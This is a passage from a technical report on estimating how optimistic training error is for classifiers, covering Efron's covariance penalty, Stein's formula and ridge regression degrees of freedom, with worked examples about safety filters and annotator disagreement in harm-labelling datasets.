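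The number of refits no longer depends on the number of items. Efron found that 200 repetitions gave reasonable estimates in his example, which used 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player. He fitted a logistic regression with two coefficients to predict success or failure from distance, and the model misclassified 31 of the 100 kicks. The estimated optimism was 1.2 percentage points, which is small because a model with two coefficients can't fit much of the noise in 100 observations. For a random sample of 20 of the kicks, the training error was 40% and the estimated optimism was 6.6 points.

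Those estimates came from a formula that requires only one fit. For logistic regression and error counts, Efron's approximation to the optimism is

(2/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · √vᵢ · φ(cᵢ/√vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the estimated variance of item i's log-odds, cᵢ is the distance from those log-odds to the threshold, and φ is the standard normal bell curve. The formula is another form of the label-flipping formula, because changing the label moves the item's log-odds by about vᵢ, and √vᵢ · φ(cᵢ/√vᵢ) is roughly the chance that the threshold lies within that move. The bootstrap, with thousands of repetitions, gave 1.2 points for the 100 kicks and 5.9 for the 20, close to the formula's values.

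Efron also tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets of 20 cases each. The training error averaged 25.4% and the same-input error 34.2%. On average, the estimated penalty was close to the difference between them. Adding it reduced the share of datasets in which the error was underestimated from 80% to 54%.

The estimated penalty worked less well as a correction for any single dataset. Its correlation with the actual gap was −0.84, so when the gap was unusually large, the estimated penalty tended to be unusually small. Efron concluded that the penalty estimates the average optimism of a fitting method, not the optimism of a particular fit. This is a limitation because a published error rate belongs to a particular filter, although it matters less when n is large and both the penalty and the gap are small.

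Efron's later survey, *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), reports a larger simulation with 200 transplant patients, 17 coefficients and 100 artificial sets of outcomes. The simulation measured error by deviance, which penalises confident wrong probabilities. The typical distance between the training error and the same-input error, summed over the patients, was 54.2, and adding the covariance penalty to the training error reduced it to 34.8. The summed covariance averaged 23.1. Akaike's information criterion, the usual shortcut, replaces this sum with the number of coefficients, which was 17.

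These conditions favoured the method, because the artificial labels came from a model of the same form as the one that had generated the data. According to the survey, the corrected error tends to be too low when the model is wrong. One remedy it describes is to draw the labels from a bigger model than the one being assessed, which reduces this bias but increases variability.

That advice has a limit with 0/1 labels, because a sufficiently big model reproduces the training labels and estimates every pᵢ as 0 or 1. Labels drawn from it are then the same every time, so no decision changes and the estimated penalty is zero. The lookup table would also get an estimate of zero if we used its own outputs as probabilities, although its true penalty is 18 points. For the same reason, the scores of a filter that has memorised its training data are a poor source for pᵢ.

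### Other measures of error

Deviance isn't squared error or a count, and the identity covers it because Efron proved a version for a whole class of error measures. Each member of the class starts from a concave function q on the interval from 0 to 1, an arch with q(0) = q(1) = 0. To score a prediction ŷ, draw the tangent to the arch at ŷ and read off its height at the label y:

Q(y, ŷ) = q(ŷ) + q′(ŷ)(y − ŷ)

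The tangent to an arch never lies below it, so the error is never negative. It is also a straight line in y, and the proof needs nothing more. Replacing the old label by a fresh one changes the error by q′(ŷᵢ)(yᵢ′ − yᵢ), and the average of this is −Cov(q′(ŷᵢ), yᵢ). With λ̂ᵢ = −q′(ŷᵢ)/2 (a standard symbol, unrelated to the penalty strength λ), the optimism is

(2/n) Σ Cov(λ̂ᵢ, yᵢ)

| Error measure | q(ŷ) | λ̂ |
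|---|---|---|
| Squared error | ŷ(1 − ŷ) | ŷ − ½ |
| Error count | the smaller of ŷ and 1 − ŷ | ½ if flagged, −½ if not |
| Deviance | −2[ŷ log ŷ + (1 − ŷ) log(1 − ŷ)] | log(ŷ/(1 − ŷ)) |

Subtracting ½ doesn't affect a covariance, so the first two rows match the results above. The third row is twice the log loss that developers commonly minimise to train classifiers, and its covariance is between the label and the log-odds. Efron's 1986 paper uses −q′ instead of −q′/2, so a factor of 2 appears in only one of the two versions.

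The identity holds for every error measure in this class, but *Excess Optimism* (2016) points out that for most of them it is hard to derive an unbiased estimate of the penalty analytically, which leaves the bootstrap. The main exception is squared error with normally distributed noise.

### Stein's formula and the hard threshold

In 1981 Charles Stein showed that, under certain conditions, the covariance equals a derivative:

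Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = σ² · E[∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ]

The derivative is the rate at which a prediction changes as its own label changes, and for many methods a developer can compute it from a single fit, without refitting or simulating labels. For ridge regression with a fixed λ, the derivatives are the leverages, the diagonal entries of the hat matrix. The formula resembles the one for label flipping, with σ² in place of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and an infinitesimal change in place of a flip.

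Stein's conditions are normal noise with constant variance and predictions that change continuously with the labels (strictly, the predictions must be "almost differentiable", which allows kinks but no jumps). Neither condition holds here, because the noise in 0/1 labels is not normal and a filter's decisions jump from one class to the other.

If we move one label gradually from 0 to 1 and refit the filter as it moves, the item's score rises smoothly, but the decision stays at 0 until the score reaches the threshold and then jumps to 1. The decision's derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. Stein's formula would therefore give a penalty of zero for any filter with a hard threshold, however closely the filter follows its training labels.

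Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, extended the formula to functions with jumps by adding a term for each one. The term is the size of the jump multiplied by the probability density of the label at the place where the jump occurs. In the simplest case, the filter flags an item when its own normally distributed label, with mean μ and variance σ², is above a threshold t. The covariance is then

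σ · φ((t − μ)/σ)

With σ = 0.3, this is 0.12 for an item whose mean lies exactly on the threshold and 0.07 for one whose mean is 0.3 away. Stein's original formula gives zero for both. In *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators*, Mikkelsen and Hansen (2016) proved for a broad class of methods that such jumps can't be ignored, even though a normally distributed label has zero probability of landing exactly on the point where the jump occurs.

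The part that Stein's formula misses can be larger than the part it finds. Tibshirani worked out a case with 100 possible coefficients, no real signal, and a method that keeps only estimates more than one standard deviation from zero. The method keeps about 32 coefficients on average, so Stein's formula would put the effective degrees of freedom at about 32, but the jumps add nearly 50 more. The lasso, a relative of ridge regression, also sets some coefficients to exactly zero, but it shrinks the ones it keeps, so its fit changes continuously with the labels. Stein's formula is therefore correct for the lasso, and its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of coefficients it keeps.

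For a discontinuous method, a developer could instead add a little random noise to all the labels, refit, and measure how much each prediction moves with the noise added to its own label. Leo Breiman and Jianming Ye proposed versions of this in the 1990s. Oliveira and colleagues showed that, unless the method is linear, it is unclear what these estimates measure. They instead make two noisy copies of the labels, adding noise to one and subtracting a rescaled version of the same noise from the other, so that the copies are independent. They fit the model to one copy and score it on the other. After adjusting for the added variance, this gives an unbiased estimate of the error for any method, even a discontinuous one, though for labels slightly noisier than the real ones. The copies are independent only if the labels are normally distributed, which labels of 0 and 1 are not, so the remaining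 options for a yes-or-no filter are label flipping and the parametric bootstrap.

### Can the penalty be negative?

The identity also allows the penalty to lower the error rate, though it has raised it in every example so far. Suppose the lookup table is reversed, so that it returns the opposite of each stored label. Its training error is 100%, but its error on fresh labels is 82%, because it is wrong only when the new label matches the stored one. The covariance is −0.09 for each prompt, so the penalty is −18 points, and the training error overstates the error on fresh labels.

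Nobody would build such a filter, but *Comment*, Zhang's response to Efron's 2004 article on covariance penalties, works out when ordinary methods can behave this way. If a fitted value never falls as its own label rises, with the other labels held fixed, the covariance is zero or positive. If the fitted value never rises, the covariance is zero or negative, and the training error tends to be too high. Zhang's argument assumes that q is smooth, which it isn't for error counts, but for independent labels the flipping formula leads to the same conclusion. The covariance is negative only if relabelling an item as harmful makes the filter less likely, on average, to flag it.

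Ridge regression can't do this when λ and the threshold are fixed, and neither can any other method that finds the exact minimum of squared error plus a fixed penalty. Let A be the score of item i when its label is 0, and B its score when its label is 1. Each of the two fits is the best possible for its own set of labels, so swapping them cannot lower the total cost. In that comparison the costs of all the other items cancel, as do the penalties on the coefficients, and what remains is

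A² + (1 − B)² ≤ B² + (1 − A)²

which simplifies to A ≤ B. The score can't fall, so with a fixed threshold the decision can't switch from flagged to not flagged. The same argument works for log loss.

It fails when training stops before reaching the minimum, or when the developer chooses λ or the threshold by looking at the same labels. Fine-tuned language models usually fall into the first case. Their total penalty is probably still positive, since training pushes each prediction towards its own label, but the penalty may be negative for some items. Decisions also vary randomly between training runs. If 1% of decisions change from one run to the next regardless of the labels, about 100 of 10,000 flips will appear to change a decision they didn't affect. Those changes go in both directions and cancel on average, provided the developer keeps the minus signs in step 3. Counting every change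 as a 1 would wrongly include this randomness in the estimated optimism.

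## What ridge regression does to the penalty

With ridge regression, a developer can estimate the covariance penalty for squared error from a single fit, without the many refits that label flipping and the parametric bootstrap require, if they fix the penalty strength λ before looking at the labels. One fit is enough because each score is then a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weight on an example's own label measures how strongly that label affects its score.

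### Leverage and effective degrees of freedom

Start with a single feature, say the number of threatening words in a prompt, measured from its average so that the values xᵢ sum to zero. Leave the intercept aside for now. Ridge regression minimises Σ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + λβ², and setting the derivative to zero gives

β̂ = Σ xₖyₖ / (Σ xₖ² + λ)

The score of prompt i is xᵢβ̂, so the prompt's own label enters its score with weight

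hᵢ = xᵢ² / (Σ xₖ² + λ)

This weight is the leverage of prompt i, hᵢ. If the labels are uncorrelated and share the same noise variance σ², the other labels add nothing to the covariance, and Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = σ²hᵢ. The leverages add up to Σxₖ²/(Σxₖ² + λ), which is 1 when λ is zero and falls towards zero as λ grows, so ridge regression makes the single coefficient count as less than one in the penalty.

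With p features, write the inputs as a table X that has one row per prompt and one column per feature. The same calculation gives

β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Many other regularised methods have no such explicit solution, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out. Multiplying by X turns the coefficients into scores:

ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

Row i of the hat matrix H lists the weights of all n labels in the score of prompt i, and the diagonal of H holds the leverages. The summed covariance is therefore σ² times the trace of H, which is the sum of its diagonal. Dividing the summed covariance by σ² gives the effective degrees of freedom (df).

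A singular value decomposition of X reduces the case of p features to the case of one. It finds combinations of the features that are uncorrelated with one another across the training prompts. If dⱼ² is the sum of squares of combination j, then, as Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, shows, ridge regression takes the least-squares fit along that combination and multiplies it by

sⱼ = dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + λ)

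This is the total leverage from the one-feature case, so

df = trace(H) = Σ sⱼ

Ridge regression shrinks combinations with small dⱼ² the most. With λ = 10, a combination with dⱼ² = 990 keeps 99% of its least-squares fit, while one with dⱼ² = 1 keeps 9%.

Putting the trace into Efron's identity gives the covariance penalty for ridge regression:

same-input error − expected training error = 2σ² df / n

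This is Mallows's correction with df in place of p. Kaufman and Rosset (2013), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?*, give it for any method whose scores are fixed weighted sums of the labels. They assume that the labels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but not that they are normally distributed, because the covariance follows directly from the weights, without Stein's formula. Having 0/1 labels therefore doesn't rule out the correction, although such labels seldom have equal variances.

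Unlike the general identity, the trace formula requires uncorrelated training labels, because otherwise the off-diagonal weights in H would also contribute to the covariance. It also requires features that do not depend on the labels, so a developer could apply it to a ridge fit on a language model's internal vectors only if that model was not trained on the same labels.

### How the penalty changes with λ

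Every sⱼ falls as λ rises, so the penalty falls too. It reaches zero only in the limit of infinite λ, when all the coefficients are zero. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) interprets df as the number of features at which ordinary least squares would have the same optimism. For example, a ridge fit with 1,000 features and a df of 25 has the same optimism as a least-squares fit with 25 features.

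At the other extreme, a model with more features than prompts can usually reproduce every training label when λ is close to zero. All the leverages are then close to 1, so df is close to n and the penalty is close to 2σ². With σ² = 0.09, the penalty is about 0.18, which is the optimism of the lookup table on its own prompts.

Most ridge fits include an unpenalised intercept, which adds exactly 1 to df, and the calculation can go wrong if this is left out. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026), for example, computes df by adding 1 to the trace of the hat matrix for centred data.

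Papers also scale λ differently. Patil and colleagues divide the squared errors by n before adding the ridge penalty, so their λ is the λ used here divided by n. Suppose a developer has 200 prompts and every dⱼ² is 200. A λ of 1 on their scale is 200 here, so sⱼ = 0.5. Using λ = 1 in the formula for sⱼ without converting it gives 0.995, which almost doubles the covariance penalty.

The trace formula assumes that the developer fixes λ. Ridge regression has a second form, which minimises the squared error subject to a budget for the total size of the coefficients. For any one set of labels, each λ gives the same coefficients as some budget. But that budget changes when the labels change, so fixing the budget is a different fitting method, and the formula does not apply to it. Kaufman and Rosset found a case in which a tighter budget increases the optimism, using two observations with variances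 of 0.1 and 3. As they enlarged the budget, measured as a radius, from 1 to 10, the optimism rose until the radius was about 2.4 and then fell. They call the example contrived, and it relies on unequal variances, but no such example exists when λ is fixed.

### Why shrinkage bias cancels

Ridge regression has a smaller penalty, but it also biases the scores. Because it shrinks the fit, its average score for a prompt differs from the average label f(xᵢ), even when a weighted sum of the features could reproduce f exactly. This difference is called shrinkage bias. The covariance penalty needs no term for it, because the bias raises training error and same-input error by the same amount.

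To see this, take one combination j and split the labels along it into a true part mⱼ and noise eⱼ with variance σ². The fit along this combination is sⱼ(mⱼ + eⱼ). What remains of the training labels is (1 − sⱼ)(mⱼ + eⱼ), and its expected square is

(1 − sⱼ)²mⱼ² + (1 − sⱼ)²σ²

Fresh labels have the same true part and new noise eⱼ′, which is independent of the fit. The expected squared error on them is

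(1 − sⱼ)²mⱼ² + σ² + sⱼ²σ²

The bias term (1 − sⱼ)²mⱼ² appears in both lines and drops out of the difference:

σ² + sⱼ²σ² − (1 − sⱼ)²σ² = 2sⱼσ²

Adding this up over the combinations and dividing by n gives 2σ² df/n again. The argument doesn't assume that f is linear. Any part of f that no combination of the features can reproduce adds its full square to both errors, so that square also cancels from their difference.

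The second of the three expressions, summed over j, splits same-input error into noise, squared bias and variance. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* gives this standard split for any fitting method. The variance part, sⱼ²σ², is important below.

### A target that exists without least squares

Textbook results on ridge regression compare the fitted coefficients with true least-squares coefficients, but these may not be unique. If two features are word counts that always agree, any division of the weight between them fits equally well. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2016), in *Singular ridge regression with homoscedastic residuals*, avoid the problem by choosing another target, namely the coefficients that ridge regression would give with unlimited data from the same source:

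B_λ = (Σₓ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹ Σₓᵧ

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features, and Σₓᵧ lists the covariance of each feature with the label. (They multiply their penalty strength by the number of training examples, n, so theirs is λ/n in the notation here.) As long as λ is above zero, the inverse exists and B_λ is unique, even if some features duplicate others or the labels don't follow a linear formula.

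Instead of a linear model, Grigoryeva and Ortega assume conditional homoscedasticity, which means that the residual y − B_λ·x has the same variance for every input x. Given x, B_λ·x is a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the variance, so the assumption is equivalent to the label noise having the same variance for every input, whatever the value of λ. They show that it holds when each label is a continuous function of some random quantity plus noise independent of that quantity.

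Their Theorem 2.3 gives the distribution of the fitted coefficients around the target for a given set of training inputs. For a single label and centred inputs, let R = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ and Z = RXᵀX, and let m be the list of average residuals at the training inputs. Then β̂ − B_λ is normally distributed with

mean = −λRB_λ + RXᵀm

covariance = σ²ZR

The first part of the mean is the pull of the penalty towards zero. The second is there because B_λ usually leaves some pattern in the labels unexplained, and a finite sample attributes part of that pattern to the features. The covariance is easier to read along a single combination of features, where the variance of the coefficient is

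σ²dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)² = sⱼ² · σ²/dⱼ²

Least squares has a variance of σ²/dⱼ², so ridge regression multiplies it by sⱼ². Hastie gives the same expression under a linear model.

Only the claim that the coefficients are normally distributed requires normal residuals. The formulas for their mean and covariance hold when the labels are independent with equal variances, because β̂ is a weighted sum of the labels.

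### The training and test error formulas

Grigoryeva and Ortega then derive the expected training error (Theorem 3.1). The general formula is long, but for a linear model with true coefficients β it shortens considerably (Corollary 3.2). With centred inputs it becomes

training error = σ² + (σ²/n)(Σ sⱼ² − 2Σ sⱼ) + bias

where the bias is (1/n) Σ (1 − sⱼ)²dⱼ²bⱼ², and bⱼ is the component of β along combination j. The bracket is never positive, so without bias the training error would always be below the noise variance.

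Their formula for the error on test data (Theorem 3.3, with Corollary 3.4 for the linear model) allows test inputs from a different distribution. Write β̄ for the average of the fitted coefficients over many rounds of labelling. The formula then amounts to

test error = E[(y − β̄·x)²] + σ² trace(E[xxᵀ]ZR)

with both averages taken over the test data. The first term is the error of the average fitted model. The second is the parameter-estimation term, which exists because the developer estimated the coefficients from a finite sample and they vary around their average.

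To get the same-input error, use the training inputs as test inputs, with fresh labels. E[xxᵀ] becomes XᵀX/n, and under the linear model the formula reduces to

same-input error = σ² + (σ²/n) Σ sⱼ² + bias

Subtracting the training error removes σ², the bias and the sum of squares. What remains is 2σ²Σsⱼ/n, the covariance penalty.

Both theorems assume normal residuals, as Theorem 2.3 does, but their proofs use only means, variances and the independence of the labels. The theorems therefore hold for any independent labels with equal variances. Each formula contains quantities that a developer doesn't know, such as the true coefficients in the bias, but these cancel when one formula is subtracted from the other, leaving σ² as the only unknown.

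### Fitting an exponential curve with polynomials

Grigoryeva and Ortega evaluate their formulas for an example in which they know how the data are generated. The input is a random number between −1 and 1, and the label is its exponential minus a constant, plus normal noise. They fit a polynomial to 20 training points, using standardised powers of the input as features and a penalty strength of 0.9, or 18 on the scale used in this report. As they raise the degree of the polynomial, the training error keeps falling, but the test error falls until degree 9 and then rises.

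They describe the rise as overfitting, since a polynomial of too high a degree starts to match the noise. The ridge penalty reduces this considerably. If the 20 inputs had exactly the variances and correlations of the uniform distribution they came from, the df would be only about 2.2, even with nine coefficients. The covariance penalty would be about 0.22σ², compared with 0.9σ² for least squares with the same number of coefficients.

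Grigoryeva and Ortega tie the best degree to their noise level, which they don't state. With noisier labels, a lower degree might have done better. They also drew new test inputs instead of reusing the 20 training inputs, so adding the covariance penalty to their training curve wouldn't reproduce the test curve exactly.

### The estimation term is not the penalty

The parameter-estimation term looks like a natural correction for training error, because it measures the harm done by fitting to a finite sample. With centred inputs and the same inputs for testing, the two quantities are

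parameter-estimation term = (σ²/n) Σ sⱼ²

covariance penalty = (2σ²/n) Σ sⱼ

For example, a developer might fit a filter to 200 prompts with 50 standardised, uncorrelated features, so that every dⱼ² is 200. The noise variance is 0.09, as in the lookup example. Setting λ to 200 makes every sⱼ 0.5.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effective degrees of freedom | 50 × 0.5 | 25 |
| Covariance penalty | 2 × 0.09 × 25 / 200 | 0.0225 |
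| Parameter-estimation term | 0.09 × 50 × 0.25 / 200 | 0.0056 |
| Training error, apart from bias | 0.09 + 0.0056 − 0.0225 | 0.0731 |
| Same-input error, apart from bias | 0.09 + 0.0056 | 0.0956 |

The penalty for least squares would be 0.045, twice that for ridge regression. A developer who added only the estimation term to the training error would report 0.0788 instead of 0.0956, closing just a quarter of the gap.

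The rest of the gap comes from noise that the fit has absorbed. Without any fitting, the average squared noise in the labels would be 0.09. The ridge fit follows some of that noise, which lowers the training error by 0.0169, to 0.0731. On fresh labels this reduction disappears, and the noise that the fit followed raises the error by 0.0056. The penalty has to correct for both amounts, so it is 0.0169 + 0.0056 = 0.0225.

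Each sⱼ is at most 1, so Σsⱼ² is at most Σsⱼ, and the estimation term is at most half of the penalty. For least squares it is exactly half. This share shrinks as λ grows, so the mistake is largest relative to the gap for the most heavily regularised models.

The mistake is easier to make because the literature also calls Σsⱼ² "degrees of freedom". In *A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter*, Cule and De Iorio (2012) use Hastie and Tibshirani's "degrees of freedom for variance" to match the variance of a ridge model's predictions to that of a regression on a few principal components. Σsⱼ² is the right quantity for that purpose. Patil and colleagues also mention a "related notion" of degrees of freedom, the trace of the squared matrix. In the example, Σsⱼ² is 12.5, and using it in place of df would halve the penalty to 0.0113.

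### A smaller penalty does not mean a better filter

The figures in the example leave out the bias, which depends on how well the features can explain the labels. If half the prompts are harmful and one label in ten is wrong, as for the lookup table, the average labels for the two kinds of prompt are 0.9 and 0.1, and their variance across prompts is 0.16. If a weighted sum of the 50 features reproduces these averages exactly, the bias is 0.16(1 − s)², where s is the common value of the sⱼ.

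| λ | df | Bias | Training error | Penalty | Same-input error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.0450 | 0.1125 |
| 25 | 44.4 | 0.0020 | 0.0698 | 0.0400 | 0.1098 |
| 200 | 25.0 | 0.0400 | 0.1131 | 0.0225 | 0.1356 |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 0.1322 | 0.2183 | 0.0041 | 0.2224 |

In every row, the training error plus the penalty equals the same-input error, even at λ = 2,000, where bias makes up more than half of the error. That row has the smallest penalty but by far the worst filter. Its training error is close to its same-input error because the model has barely fitted the labels, including their noise.

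Ridge regression with a moderate λ of 25 does slightly better than least squares (0.1098 against 0.1125), although it removes only a ninth of the penalty. Regularisation helps here when it reduces variance by more than it adds bias. If a developer used such a table to choose λ from real labels, λ would no longer be fixed in advance and the formula would no longer be exact.

### Counting wrong decisions with a single fit

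The trace formula doesn't apply to error counts, because a decision is not a weighted sum of the labels. But label flipping takes much less computation with ridge regression.

With a fixed λ, changing the label of prompt i from 0 to 1 raises its score by exactly hᵢ. The developer can therefore work out its score under either label from a single fit:

score with label 0 = ŷᵢ − hᵢyᵢ

score with label 1 = ŷᵢ − hᵢyᵢ + hᵢ

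The prompt adds its noise variance to the summed covariance only if the first score is below the threshold and the second is at or above it. The leverages must include the intercept, which adds 1/n to each.

In the example with λ = 200, the average leverage is 25/200, or 0.125 (0.13 with the intercept). Only prompts that score close to the threshold can contribute to the correction to the error rate. Suppose 16 of the 200 do. The estimated rise is 16 × 0.09 = 1.44 misses and the same number of false alarms, so the correction to the overall error rate is 2.88/200, or 1.44 percentage points. The squared-error penalty of 0.0225 can't replace this figure, because moving the threshold would change the number of prompts close to it, and therefore the correction to the error rate, but not the squared-error penalty.

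### Where the noise variance comes from

The penalty is proportional to σ², so an estimate of σ² that is 50% too high makes the penalty 50% too high. When there are clearly more prompts than features, the developer can estimate σ² from a separate least-squares fit, which has no shrinkage bias if the linear model is right. In the example, the least-squares fit has a training error of 0.0675. Dividing this by 1 − 50/200 corrects for the noise that the 50 coefficients have fitted and gives an estimate of 0.09.

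Estimating σ² from the ridge fit itself is less reliable, because its residuals contain bias as well as noise. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) ignores the bias and divides the average squared residual by 1 − r/n, where r is the sum of the fourth roots of the sⱼ. The fourth root was chosen because it worked well in simulations at moderate noise levels. In the example, the rule estimates σ² as about 0.093 with λ = 25, which is close to the true value. With λ = 200 the estimate is about 0.144, which inflates the penalty from 0.0225 to 0.036. A developer who uses the rule should therefore apply it to a lightly regularised fit, even if the final filter has a large λ.

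When there are at least as many features as prompts, least squares can reproduce every label, which leaves no residuals for estimating σ². In that case, Timmermans and Alvarez fit the model on each half of the data, score it on the other half, and work back from that error to σ². This again ignores bias. It also makes the penalty less necessary, because the held-out error is already an estimate of the model's error on new inputs, although for a model fitted to half as many prompts.

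## Why labels are not equally noisy, and what that does to the correction

The methods above all estimate σ² as a single number for the whole training set. One number is enough only under conditional homoscedasticity, the assumption that label noise has the same variance for every input. Safety labels violate this assumption because annotators disagree about some items far more often than others. Efron's identity still holds for such labels, but the ridge formula 2σ²df/n may not, and the penalty it gives can be several times too small.

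### Noise that adds and noise that multiplies

Grigoryeva and Ortega need the assumption for their error formulas, and they check it for three ways of generating labels. The first is a linear formula plus noise that is independent of the input. For a given input, only the noise varies, so the residual has the same variance as the noise.

The second is the case described earlier, a continuous function f of some random quantity ξ plus independent noise. By their Proposition 2.7, the assumption then holds however badly a weighted sum of the features fits f. The third multiplies the signal by the noise:

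y = f(ξ) · ε

The variance given ξ is now f(ξ)²σ², so the assumption fails unless |f| is constant. Where the signal is twice as large, the noise variance is four times as large. Ratings of harm might behave like this if annotators had to estimate the damage in money, since they would probably disagree by a factor rather than by a fixed amount.

The noise in a 0/1 label depends on the signal, so the proposition doesn't apply, even though the label can look like the second case. The signal is p, the chance that the item gets the label "harmful", and the label is p plus noise. The noise is 1 − p when the label is 1 and −p when it is 0. Its variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for p = 0.01, 0.09 for p = 0.1 and 0.25 for p = 0.5.

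These variances are equal only if every item has either the same p or 1 minus that p. This was true of the lookup table's labels because annotators had a one in ten chance of mislabelling each prompt, so p was always 0.1 or 0.9. Error rates are unlikely to be this uniform across any real set of prompts.

### How much annotators disagree

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had human annotators label 392 HarmBench conversations using long written definitions. The definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long. Berlin and Swanda counted how often a fixed group of three annotators did not all agree on the user's intent.

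We can estimate the average noise variance from those counts. Three independent labels, each positive with probability p, disagree with probability 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p). This is three times the variance of a single label, so a third of the share of split votes estimates the average variance.

| Category | Split votes | Average noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 0.008 |
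| Harassment | 4.3% | 0.014 |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 0.100 |

The label variance for non-violent crime is 13 times that for hate speech. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so most of these conversations are plainly not hate speech, and a set of borderline insults would probably give a higher variance for hate speech. Still, a developer who fits one filter to several categories may well be combining labels whose variances differ this much.

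Label noise also depends on the source of the content. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators judged whether responses were safe. They were unanimous on every response in the Alpaca set, but on only 64% of those in Puzzler, a jailbreak set. *CourtGuard* summarises agreement by Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and its average of 0.786 counts as "substantial". However, kappa is a poor guide to noise variance because it also depends on how common each label is. Of two other jailbreak sets, DAN had a lower kappa than GCG (0.527 against 0.725), even though annotators were unanimous on 92% of DAN and only 80% of GCG.

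People seem to find a chatbot's answers harder to judge than users' questions. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with labels from a language model, asked ten people to check each item in a sample. Individual annotators matched the benchmark's label 88.1% of the time for its original queries and 72.6% of the time for responses. The average noise variance is therefore at most 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105 for the queries and 0.199 for the responses. It could be much lower, because when all ten people reject a label, the label is probably wrong but there is no disagreement between annotators. (Replacing the people with models doesn't remove disagreement either: pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026).)

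The average variance of the labels doesn't show whether the noise is spread evenly. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), two annotators agreed on about 90% of 500 French comments, which implies an average variance of 0.05. This could happen if every comment had a p of about 0.05, or if a fifth of the comments had a p of 0.5 and the rest were certain. The main annotator marked nearly 10% of cases "maybe", which suggests something closer to the second pattern.

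The same annotator later relabelled the comments and repeated 97–98% of the original labels. This gives an average variance of about 0.0125, a quarter of the figure for two different people. The right figure depends on who would supply the fresh labels. If a company will always judge its filter by the labels of its one reviewer, the smaller figure applies.

### Weighting each variance by its leverage

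For ridge regression with a fixed λ and independent labels, the covariance between a label and its own score is the item's leverage hᵢ times its variance vᵢ. The identity then gives

same-input error − expected training error = (2/n) Σ vᵢhᵢ

*On Measuring Model Complexity in Heteroscedastic Linear Regression* (Luan, Lee and Zhu, 2022) extends the effective degrees of freedom to unequal noise by multiplying each leverage by the item's variance relative to the average and summing the results.

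The pooled formula, 2σ²df/n with σ² as the average of the vᵢ, differs from the correct penalty by a simple amount:

(2/n) Σ vᵢhᵢ − 2σ²df/n = 2 × (covariance of vᵢ and hᵢ across the items)

Unequal noise is therefore harmless as long as noisy items have, on average, the same leverage as the others.

Suppose annotators are nearly certain about 180 of 200 prompts, with p = 0.01, and split evenly on the other 20. The average variance is (180 × 0.0099 + 20 × 0.25)/200 = 0.0339. With 25 effective degrees of freedom, the pooled penalty is 2 × 0.0339 × 25/200 = 0.0085, regardless of how the leverages are distributed.

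| Leverage of a contested prompt | Leverage of a clear prompt | Pooled penalty | Correct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0085 | 0.0085 |
| 0.4 | 0.094 | 0.0085 | 0.0217 |
| 0.05 | 0.133 | 0.0085 | 0.0049 |

In the second row the correct penalty, 0.0217, is about 2.6 times the pooled one, and the 20 contested prompts account for 0.0200 of it. In the third row the pooled penalty is too large, which makes the filter look worse than it is.

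Both patterns can occur. Leverage is high for items with unusual features, because few other labels help to determine their scores. Suppose the model only predicts the average label in each of the two groups. Each of the 20 contested prompts then has a leverage of 1/20, and each clear one has 1/180. The sum Σvᵢhᵢ is 0.25 + 0.0099 = 0.26, while the pooled formula gives 2 × 0.0339 = 0.068, so the pooled penalty is too small by a factor of 3.8. In a real training set, prompts that use coded slang or elaborate role-play may likewise be both rare and hard to judge.

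The opposite pattern is likely if a filter's only feature is the number of threatening words and half of the prompts are harmful. The clear cases then lie at both ends of the scale and the contested ones near the middle, where leverage is lowest. The disagreement studies above don't report leverages, so developers have to compute them for their own filter.

A developer who knows nothing about the individual variances can still put an upper limit on the penalty. With independent labels it is at most 0.5 df/n, because no 0/1 label has a variance above 0.25 and ridge leverages are never negative. In the example this limit is 0.0625, almost three times the correct value in the second row.

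### Error counts suffer more

The pooled formula can be right by chance for squared error, but this is less likely for counts of wrong decisions, where only prompts with scores close to the threshold add to the correction. If the scores roughly track p and the threshold is 0.5, those prompts are the contested ones, with p near 0.5.

Suppose that 16 of the 200 decisions depend on the prompt's own label and that all 16 prompts are contested, with a label variance of 0.25. The expected rise is then 16 × 0.25 = 4 more misses and 4 more false alarms, or 4 percentage points on the overall error rate. Using the average variance of 0.0339 would give an estimate of 0.54 points. The average would be much less misleading at a lower threshold such as 0.05, because prompts near that threshold have a p of about 0.05 and a variance of about 0.05.

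### Majority votes and consensus sets

Many developers collect several labels per item and keep the majority label, which reduces the noise but makes it more unequal across items. With three votes, a clear prompt with p = 0.01 gets the wrong label about 3 times in 10,000, so the label's variance falls from 0.0099 to 0.0003. For a prompt on which annotators split evenly, the variance stays at 0.25. In the second row of the table, the correct penalty would fall only to 0.0201, while the pooled penalty would fall to 0.0063, so their ratio would grow from 2.6 to 3.2.

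Fitting to the average of the three votes works better here, because averaging divides every variance, and therefore the penalty, by three. The corrected error then estimates the error against fresh averages of three votes, not against single labels.

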